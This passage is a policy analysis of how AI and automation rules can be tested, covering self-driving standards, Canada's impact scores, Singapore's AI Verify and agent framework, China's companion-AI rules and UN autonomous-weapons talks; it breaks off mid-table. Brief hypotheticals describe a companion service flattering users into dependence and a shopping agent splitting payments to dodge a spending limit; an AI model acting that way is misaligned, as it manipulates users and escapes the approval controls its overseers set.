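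The central requirement is a safety case, a structured file of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its taxi does not hit pedestrians who cross in heavy rain. It would argue that the taxi slows down enough for its sensors to detect them in time, and support the argument with 50,000 simulated crossings, 300 track runs and several months of driving on public roads (the numbers are invented). The authority examines the file and tests the vehicle. It also audits the company's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find hazards, approve software and learn from failures. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report on its performance.

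In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach makes sense because a list of numerical limits for every junction, animal, roadworks layout and type of weather would never be complete, and a manufacturer could tune its software to the list. A car that brakes perfectly for a dummy at 12 metres may still fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress. An audit can reveal that the company never looked for such cases.

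Under the regulation, two authorities may now reach different verdicts on the same safety case, because the standard they apply is freedom from "unreasonable" risk. The general benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver, but this time without a formula for every manoeuvre. States that apply the regulation must accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer has some incentive to apply to the least demanding authority. How well the system works will depend largely on whether the authorities compare their decisions. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

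### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, uses the same hypothetical driver as its standard. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. Courts apply it after the event to one person's driving on one occasion, whereas a minister has to apply it in advance to software that will drive thousands of cars.

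In June 2026 the UK government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under these principles, vehicles should, among other things, obey traffic law, respond to hazards "proactively", behave predictably, adapt to the weather and interact safely with vulnerable road users. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), with the principles still in draft.

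The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had earlier considered three possible standards, based on a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the average driver. The choice can determine whether a fleet passes. Suppose all drivers cause 100 injuries over a certain distance, and careful, sober and attentive drivers would cause 60 over the same distance. A fleet that causes 80 is safer than current human driving, which is roughly the comparison in the German ordinance, but it fails the British standard.

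Some respondents thought the British standard was too low for machines, which don't get drunk or tired. The Department for Transport replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a stricter British rule would diverge from the UN's and delay the benefits. But nobody has defined the British standard, "careful and competent", in a measurable way either, which weakens the first argument. The department found no clear definition of the phrase in the responses, and members of the public who discussed it in workshops often found it ambiguous.

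Officials considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable in places, and collision figures arrive only after the minister has had to decide. They chose instead to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems, with a more precisely defined reference driver who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

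An examiner's judgement is less repeatable than a formula but covers more. An examiner will notice a car that hesitates at every junction or edges towards people on a crossing, even if the car always keeps the minimum distance set by a formula.

### Which of the 20 rules a vehicle can fail

The table sorts the German rules by how far an authority could test them in 2026 under the German law and ordinance or Regulation 157. Some placements are debatable.

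| What an authority can do | German rules |
|---|---|
| Stage a test that the vehicle passes or fails | Avoid accidents (5); make clear and record who is in control (16); no abrupt handover to the driver (17); reach a safe condition unaided (19) |
| Inspect software, data or documents, without a fixed limit | Less harm than human driving (2); people before property (7); no selection of victims (9); resistance to attack (14); users' control of their data (15); safe self-learning systems (18) |
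| No test of the vehicle | Purpose of the technology (1); public licensing (3); personal freedom (4); no compulsory use (6); true dilemmas (8); accountability and liability (10, 11); public information (12); no total surveillance through central control (13); driver education (20) |

The four rules in the first row concern events that a technician can produce on demand. Under Regulation 157, for example, if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its emergency stop. German inspectors may create artificial faults, so they can cut a driverless vehicle's radio link and check whether it reaches a safe state. Most of the rules in the last row place duties on legislators, courts or schools, so testing a car cannot show whether they are met.

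Rule 8, by contrast, does concern the car. Under it, programmers should leave dilemmas undecided, but a test can only record what the car does. If the car brakes in its lane every time, an inspector cannot tell whether the manufacturer declined to program a response to dilemmas or programmed the same response to all of them.

The ban on selecting victims is difficult to test. A test could compare how a car responds to a child-sized dummy and an adult-sized one, but a careful car should treat them differently in ordinary traffic because children run into the road without looking. Requiring identical behaviour would therefore penalise good driving. The ban applies only once an accident is unavoidable, and such cases are hard to stage realistically. The authority can demand access to the software and search it for a rule about age, but a system that has learned to drive from examples may not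 contain an explicit rule of this kind.

The German ordinance includes at least a partial test of courtesy to pedestrians. A vehicle must stay more than three seconds from a collision with anyone who has priority, for instance at a pedestrian crossing, unless the manufacturer can justify a different figure. That is 25 metres at 30 km/h, which most pedestrians would find considerate, but only 4.2 metres at 5 km/h. A car that creeps towards an old man on a crossing at that speed complies if it stays five metres away, but he may well feel that it is hurrying him.

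A better test could measure how pedestrians react to the car. An authority might ask 300 volunteers of different ages to cross in front of it, and fail it if more than 15 of them break step or turn back (these figures are also invented). The creeping car would fail this test. But the test would favour a car that stops for everyone standing near the kerb, so it would also need a limit on needless stops. Another weakness is that volunteers on a test track know nobody will let the car hit them. Some of what the British draft means by "being considerate" could still become a requirement, though the limits would probably differ between Munich and Naples.

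Fair distribution of risk is harder, because it raises the same problem of definition as COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending. Take a fleet that replaces human drivers over the same distance, with these illustrative results:

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| Total | 120 | 56 | −53% |

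The fleet clearly does less harm than human drivers. It also satisfies the British draft, under which vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", since no group's risk has increased. But it does not reduce risk in equal measure, which was the German Commission's condition for programming that minimises casualties, because pedestrians now make up 29% of the injured instead of 17%. Fairness could be defined as equal percentage reductions or as equal remaining risk per hour on the road.

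Even with a definition, the evidence would come late. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse. Pedestrians are about a quarter of those killed, so showing the same for them alone would take about 2.4 billion miles. Injuries are more frequent, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The company reported that its vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. An established fleet can therefore report results for each group of road users, but a manufacturer applying for its first approval has no such record.

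Before approving a car, an authority could test whether its sensors recognise some people less reliably than others, which is one cause of unequal risk. If a car misses 0.5% of adults and 3% of children, it is six times as likely to overlook a child. The German ban on weighting lives by personal features would not cover this disparity, because nobody has given the children's lives less weight.

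## National scores, software tests and conduct rules for civil AI, 2019 to 2026

Software that decides benefit claims or keeps lonely people company can't be tested by measuring something physical, such as stopping distance. Governments have tried three other ways to check whether such systems follow ethical principles. Canada scores each system's risks and sets duties according to the score. Singapore offers software that tests a company's claims about its AI, and China prescribes how chatbots must behave in particular situations.

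### Canada's impact score

Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments, not companies. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment, including systems that only assist an official. Before putting one into service, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's likely effects, and publish the results. (UNESCO later produced an impact assessment of its own.)

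The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the scoring rule in force in 2026. Its 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, cover matters such as whether the decision can be reversed, whether the program keeps learning while in use, and whether it handles personal information. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern mitigation, such as whom the department consulted and how clients can appeal. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise, the risk score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

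Suppose a department wants a program to decide on grants that help disabled people adapt their homes. All the points below are invented.

| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 31 | 52 |
| Data | 31 | 55 |
| Total | 98 | 169 |

Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction. With 61, its score stays at 98, or 58% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. With one more point, perhaps for consulting another group of clients, the score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and the system moves to Level II. The table below gives the main duties at each level in the 2023 text of the directive.

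| Level and score | Outside scrutiny | Who may decide | Staff and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact (0–25%) | No expert review; no notice to clients | The system alone | No special duties |
| II, moderate (26–50%) | Review by at least one expert; plain-language notice to clients; analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | The system alone | Documentation for staff |
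| III, high (51–75%) | As for Level II, plus a published description of the system | A person must make the final decision | Training courses; recovery plans; approval by the department's most senior official |
| IV, very high (76–100%) | As for Level III, but with at least two experts | A person must make the final decision | Recurring training, with checks that staff complete it; approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

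So in the invented case, a single mitigation point settles whether an official has to decide each application. A department with 61 points gets the same score as one with none, so it has little reason to make modest improvements unless they bring its total to 62. The designers may have wanted to stop departments from cancelling out a serious risk with a few easy points. The 15% limit also serves that purpose, because the reduction can lower a system by only one level, and only if the system is not far above the boundary.

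The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who do not know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. Suppose the grants program comes from a supplier who will not say how it cleaned its data, and officials cannot answer five questions worth three points each. The risk score drops from 98 to 83, which is again Level II, but this time without any mitigation by the department. The department must repeat the assessment before launch, when it should know more, but it may still know little about a program it bought.

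Some duties apply at every level, including testing the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a comparison of national rules. The directive sets no limit on the amount of bias found. If the grants program wrongly refuses 4% of eligible English speakers and 9% of eligible French speakers, a department that tests for the difference has met the testing requirement, though the result might well breach Canadian discrimination law.

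IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* reported that the Treasury Board updated the directive in 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. The type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

### What the published assessments show

The directive is therefore mainly a test of departments. Anyone can check whether a department has published an assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* found only 18 published assessments in 2024, five years after the directive took effect.

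Treasury Board staff had already identified problems with the directive. The Government of Canada's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists scope, expert review and the timing of publication among them. In April 2023 the government extended the directive to internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launch.

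In November 2025 Canada published its first register of federal AI systems, which covers 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems serve government staff internally. Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many of the 409 systems needed an assessment. Dividing 18 by 409 would not give that rate, because many of the systems make no decision about a client, and some were still experiments, which the directive excludes. However, an internal tool that sorts claims for an official may well fall under the directive.

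In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Scassa suggested linking each entry to its impact assessment, and noted that only some of the assessments were on the government's open-data portal. Such links would let an outsider compare an assessment's date with the system's launch date. Das and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that people can see the systems in the register but cannot contest them, because it presents AI as reliable tooling and leaves out the discretion, training and uncertainty involved in using it.

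The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning system that helps manage the employment-insurance workload. The system has 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. On the current scale, that is 18% of the maximum risk, which puts the system at Level I, where the department has no duty to commission an expert review or notify clients. The mitigation points are 38% of those available, too few to affect the score. Citizens can use these figures to argue that a system affecting the handling of unemployed people's claims deserves a higher level, but they cannot tell from the score alone whether the system makes mistakes.

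### Singapore's software tests

Singapore's approach started with the system's performance. Its data-protection commission, PDPC, published a first testing framework with 12 principles in *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021). The government launched a fuller version, AI Verify, in 2022. Companies use it voluntarily and, according to MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, can verify the "claimed performance" of their own systems. How much a company has to verify therefore depends on how much it claims.

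Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset* lists AI Verify's 11 principles. The toolkit described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) has technical tests for three of them:

- **Technical tests and process checks:** fairness, explainability and robustness.
- **Process checks only:** transparency, repeatability, safety, security, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being.

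A technical test runs the program on data and measures the results. To test robustness, for instance, the toolkit can blur or distort a set of images and compare the program's accuracy before and after. If accuracy falls from 94% to 81%, the report gives both figures, and the customer has to decide whether the drop matters. It probably does for a program that interprets X-rays, but may not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

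A process check examines what the company has done. Each item in AI Verify's checklist gives a desired outcome, the steps towards it and the evidence that the company took them. As evidence of human oversight, a company might provide a written procedure that lets staff overrule the program. The procedure shows that someone has considered the matter, but staff who are busy or trust the program may never use it.

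A company could measure oversight more directly by inserting 40 deliberately wrong recommendations into 2,000 real cases and requiring staff to catch at least 36 (these figures are invented). This would show whether the reviewers are paying attention, though they may read more carefully while they know a test is under way. It would not show whether they have the authority to stop the program altogether, which is also part of human oversight.

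The 2023 toolkit was built for programs that sort cases into categories or predict a number. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that Singapore has added a separate toolkit, called Project Moonshot, for chatbots and other applications built on language models, and that it consulted in 2025 on a draft starter kit for testing their safety.

### Two fairness tests that a faultless program cannot both pass

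A company can run a technical test for fairness, but it must first choose a definition of fairness. In the COMPAS example, the definitions conflicted because the program made mistakes. Under other definitions, even a program that makes no mistakes can fail the test.

A hypothetical bank has 100 loan applicants in each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group B are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan. One common test, equal opportunity, requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups. Another requires that both groups have the same approval rate across all applicants, qualified or not. The bank considers three policies.

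| | Approve exactly the qualified | Approve 45 in each group | Approve 60 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and B | 60 and 30 | 45 and 45 | 60 and 60 |
| Qualified people refused in A and B | 0 and 0 | 15 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Unqualified people approved in A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 15 | 0 and 30 |
| Equal opportunity | Pass (100% and 100%) | Fail (75% and 100%) | Pass (100% and 100%) |
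| Equal approval rates | Fail (60% and 30%) | Pass | Pass |

The first policy makes no errors and fails the second test. Approving 45 people in each group passes that test, but 15 people in group A who would have repaid are refused. Approving 60 in each group passes both tests, but the bank then lends to 30 people in group B who will not repay. The bank loses money, and the borrowers may end up with debts they cannot clear.

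Supporters of equal opportunity can argue that a lender should judge people by whether they will repay. Supporters of equal approval rates can reply that the label "qualified" depends on the bank's records. If the bank classed people as unqualified because they had never had a bank account, some of the 70 in group B might have repaid. This is a validation problem, because a test that assumes the bank's labels are correct cannot identify those people.

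AI Verify lets each company choose the measure, using a decision tree as guidance. This is reasonable for a toolkit that has to serve both banks and hospitals, but a company can run several measures and publish the one its program passes. To make this a testable requirement, a regulator would have to specify the measure and the largest acceptable difference, and defend both publicly.

### The American risk framework

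The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, leaves even more to the organisation. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying a diagnostic program, for example, would assign responsibility for it, identify whom it could harm, measure its errors and decide what to do about them. The framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so two hospitals could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about a program that misses 3% of tumours.

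In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework was still voluntary in 2026. *SCITUS* adapts it to Canadian rules, including the impact assessment.

### China's rules for human-like services

China also began with general norms. In September 2021, the expert committee that had issued the eight principles of 2019 published ethical norms for AI. They contain six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and human control, and 18 more specific norms for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. Most are as general as the earlier principles, but the passage on human control is more definite. Under it, people should be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or halt a system at any time. The norms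 set no deadline for the system to respond and no penalty.

By 2026 Chinese regulators were writing procedures and penalties. New measures on ethics review require organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) describe these measures as turning abstract principles into procedures that can be carried out and reviewed. A second set of measures governs the behaviour of AI companions and similar services.

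The regulator published a draft of these rules on 27 December 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that their effect would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It covers services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they do the same.

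City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, contains the following duties, among others.

| Situation | What the provider must do | How far an inspector can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone uses the service | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI | Easily, though the rules do not fix the wording or size of the notice |
| Continuous use passes two hours, and every two hours after that | Remind the user to watch the time | Fully, once "continuous" has a definition |
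| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the conversation | Largely, but "promptly" has no limit in seconds |
| The user seems overly dependent | Show a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI | Partly; there is no threshold for dependence |
| The user shows extreme emotion | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help | Partly; assessors have to judge the content |
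| The user clearly faces suicide, self-harm or major financial loss | Intervene with assistance and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact | Partly; there is no detection rate or deadline |
| The user is under 18 | Offer no virtual relatives or partners | Largely, if the provider knows the user's age |
| At all times | Avoid flattering users to the point of dependence | Hardly at all |

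The two-hour reminder comes closest to a testable requirement. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties it to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. An inspector can keep a conversation running for 120 minutes and check whether the reminder appears. The word "continuous" is the weak point, because if a ten-minute pause resets the clock, someone could chat for three periods of 115 minutes, almost six hours in total, without seeing a reminder. A standard could specify that breaks of less than 30 minutes do not reset the clock and that the reminder must appear within one minute of the limit. Users could still dismiss it with a tap, and whether reminders reduce dependence needs research.

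The draft was stricter on this point and several others. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have required a reminder to pause, not just to watch the time. It would also have required a notice that the content came from AI when users first used the service and each time they logged in again. The final text drops these two triggers, which an inspector could produce at will. However, the final text is stricter about children. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent, but the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for them altogether.

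The most important change is that the final rules no longer require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly announces an intention to commit suicide or self-harm. An inspector could have tested the draft requirement by typing such a statement and timing how long a person took to reply. The final rules instead require the provider to intervene and notify the user's contact, so a provider might comply with an automated offer of help and a telephone call. This will be better than nothing for many users, but the call could make matters worse for a woman whose emergency contact is the husband she fears.

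Detection is a problem under either version. In an invented example, a service has 100,000 conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user is in real danger. The provider can set its detector to be sensitive or cautious.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger whom it detects | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other conversations flagged by mistake | 999 of 99,900 (1%) | 100 of 99,900 (0.1%) |
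| Share of alerts that are mistaken | 91% | 56% |

The cautious setting spares about 900 families a day a frightening and needless call, but it misses 15 more people in danger. The measures require providers to protect both safety and privacy but do not specify how to weigh them. A testable requirement would need a minimum for the first row and a maximum for the second. Clinicians could write several hundred test conversations, including some where the user is joking or quoting a song. A detector that does well on these conversations may still miss a teenager who uses slang the clinicians have never heard.

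The ban on excessive flattery may matter more to most users than any of the timed duties, but it is the hardest to test. A companion that agrees with everything is pleasant to use, and a provider earns more when people keep using it. Researchers could have a simulated user propose giving up all her friends and count how often the service approves. This would catch crude cases, but it would miss a service that gradually leads her to confide in no one else.

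Before the rules were final, SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expected national standards to supply the missing thresholds, because numerical limits are hard to define in a general text. Two weeks after the rules took effect, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported that such standards still needed to be developed. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for unclear concepts and for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They would consider a user's mental state, so that a severely depressed 35-year-old man, for example, could qualify for special protection.

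The fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000) for a provider that refuses to correct a breach, or up to 200,000 yuan if a breach endangers life or health and causes harm. Companies are likely to worry more that authorities can order a service to stop, and that app stores must check that a service has completed its safety assessment and filings before listing it. A provider must submit an assessment at launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

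### Disclosure in South Korea and agents in Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has narrower conduct rules, mostly about disclosure. A company must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative AI, or on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending. It must also label generative AI output, and make realistic artificial sound, images and video clearly recognisable as artificial. A company that fails to give advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

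An inspector can easily establish whether a notice exists, but a pale grey line at the foot of the screen might satisfy a checklist even if nobody notices it. For a stricter test, the inspector could ask 300 people, after ten minutes with the service, whether they had been dealing with a person or a machine, and fail the service if more than six gave the wrong answer. (The numbers are again invented.) This would test whether disclosure achieves its purpose, but it costs far more than looking at a screenshot, and a small company could reasonably complain that it cannot predict the result.

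Disclosure is less useful when an AI acts on someone's behalf. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, such as finding a flight, booking it and paying. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which actions, especially costly or irreversible ones, need a person's approval. It also covers testing agents before release, monitoring them afterwards and informing users.

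A company could turn the advice on approval into a requirement that its shopping agent never pays more than 200 Singapore dollars without the user's consent. This rule is easy to test because a simulated shop can offer the agent thousands of purchases and record each payment. The agent could still spend 450 dollars without consent in three payments of 150, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. If the limits are so low that the agent asks for approval 60 times a day, its user will soon agree without reading, and the agent will pass every test while nobody supervises it. The Singapore framework warns companies about such over-reliance on automation but does not set a threshold for excessive approval requests.

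## UN talks on autonomous weapons, from the 2019 principles to the 2026 mandate

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that injure people excessively or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its parties began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject in 2016. The group is "open-ended" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025), so any party may send a delegation. Most delegates are diplomats, but some are military officers, lawyers or engineers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups attend as observers. The group works by consensus, so it has agreed only on what the United States, Russia and their critics could all accept.

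### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one, on interaction between humans and machines, in 2019. The Convention's parties endorsed all eleven that November. The principles rely heavily on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. Under IHL, forces may attack only fighters and military objects, must take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

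| What the principles demand | Principles, shortened |
|---|---|
| States obey existing law, and people stay responsible | IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use is lawful. States ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command. |
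| States examine weapons before using them | A state determines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. It considers hacking, terrorism and proliferation. It assesses and reduces risks during design, testing and deployment. |
| Negotiators approach the subject in a certain way | They consider whether the technology could help forces comply with IHL. They do not treat machines as if they were human. They do not hamper peaceful uses of autonomy. They regard the Convention as an appropriate forum. |

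Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over 12 square kilometres for 40 minutes and attacks any vehicle it classifies as a tank. IHL applies to every weapon, lawful or unlawful, so the principle that it applies doesn't help the army determine whether this drone is lawful. The principle on human-machine interaction sets no minimum, and the amount required depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The army must carry out a legal review, but it meets that requirement even if it approves a bad weapon. (Canada's directive on automated decisions has the same weakness.) The last four principles are addressed to negotiators and don't apply to the drone.

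### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft he revised after each round of talks. The group met formally for 30 days in all.

The UN's online transcripts, including *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), cover the last days of bargaining. Speech-recognition software produces them, and the UN warns that they are not official records, so quotations from speakers may contain small errors.

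On 3 September 2026, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that had been in the draft since at least December 2025. In that month's version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the paragraph provided that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. In den Bosch thought "should" would weaken duties that states already had, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis", while South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood.

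The group still had not finished the next evening, so In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and the group adopted its report that night. According to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

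### A definition by capability

The elements begin by characterising the weapons they cover. The United States had long thought a definition unnecessary because IHL applies to every weapon. In 2024, however, it conceded that delegations disagreed about outcomes partly because they had different weapons in mind.

Much of the disagreement was over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the verb "identify". In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a definition covering systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) recorded. By September 2025 the draft covered systems that "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described the missing verb as one of the most debated issues of that week. A definition that requires more functions covers fewer weapons. If a commander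 tells a missile to look for a certain type of radar, a government could argue that the commander has identified the target and that the missile is therefore not an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 draft restored "identify" but added that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon when a human sets the parameters of its targets.

The adopted wording appears in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, on EJIL: Talk!. Under this wording, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The system must be "capable" of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it, with loss of life as the result, while no human operator intervenes. The text's own verbs for the three functions are "identify", "select" and "engage".

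According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the group understood this to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or its designers' intent. The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it. By contrast, the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Engineers can test what a weapon is capable of even if its maker disputes what it was designed for. For example, they can switch off a drone's radio and see whether it attacks a dummy tank on a firing range.

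The test is less clear when software restricts the weapon. If the manufacturer has disabled the drone's autonomous mode and sells an update that enables it, lawyers can argue about whether the drone is "capable" before the update.

Weapons that forces can use in two ways raise a similar difficulty. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) describes a missile that can recognise and attack tanks by itself. Under US military definitions, it is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but can be autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area. If capability were the only test, the missile would be an autonomous weapon in both cases. But the agreed text also refers to a "specific group of targets", which In den Bosch explained as a group determined by the people planning the attack, such as a particular formation. He contrasted this with a class of targets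 from which the system chooses, and said that specifying only a class does not take a system outside the characterisation. The contrast suggests that an attack on a tank picked by a person might fall outside it, in which case the missile's classification would depend partly on how it is used.

Sari's main objection is about networks. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for instance, a weather station whose data a missile battery does not need. The later wording was "operating together", which In den Bosch said meant the same. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, in combinations that change during the battle. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review because it could contribute to an attack.

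### Human judgement and control

Campaigners had asked for "meaningful human control", but the drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Broadly, judgement concerns the decision to use the weapon in given circumstances, and control concerns being able to limit or stop what it then does.

The term "context-appropriate" sensibly allows the degree of human control to vary with the situation. A missile flying at 300 metres a second will reach a ship 50 seconds after being detected 15 kilometres away. If several come at once, the crew cannot approve every shot and has to decide beforehand when to switch the defences to automatic. The operator of a drone circling over a town for 40 minutes may have time to approve each attack. But a government that wants less control over the drone can also call its practice context-appropriate.

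The status of the phrase also changed. The November 2024 draft prohibited the use of systems that operate without such control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the December 2025 draft, control and judgement were "needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and states "should" ensure them through a list of measures. This standard is nearly circular, because a weapon needs whatever amount of control makes its use lawful. When In den Bosch presented the adopted report, he spoke of "control and human judgment", without the qualifier, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

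### Which measures could someone check?

The measures are the most concrete part of the text. The table uses the December 2025 draft, and the group changed some of the wording before adoption. By July 2026, it had removed the restriction to military objects in the last row.

| Measure in the draft, shortened | What an engineer could check | What a legal reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Whether the weapon launches without an authorised person's code | Whether someone recorded an assessment, though not how much thought went into it |
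| Limits on the types of target | How often the weapon confuses, say, tanks with tractors | Whether the listed types are lawful targets in this conflict |
| Limits on duration, area and number of attacks | Whether the weapon keeps to the figures, once a commander has set them | Whether the figures suit the place; the draft has no maximum |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | Whether the stored instructions are the same after a flight as before it | Which changes count as significant |
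| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation | The seconds between the command and the response | How many seconds are acceptable |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | Whether the weapon ever leaves the perimeter | Whether an object was military at the moment of the strike |

Engineers could therefore test nearly all of these measures once someone had supplied the numbers. The limits on area and duration also reduce the number of civilian vehicles that the drone could mistake for a tank. Suppose that 24 such vehicles cross its 12 square kilometres during its 40 minutes, and that it has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one (all the figures are invented). The chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.995²⁴, or about 11%.

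| Area and time | Civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one mistaken attack |
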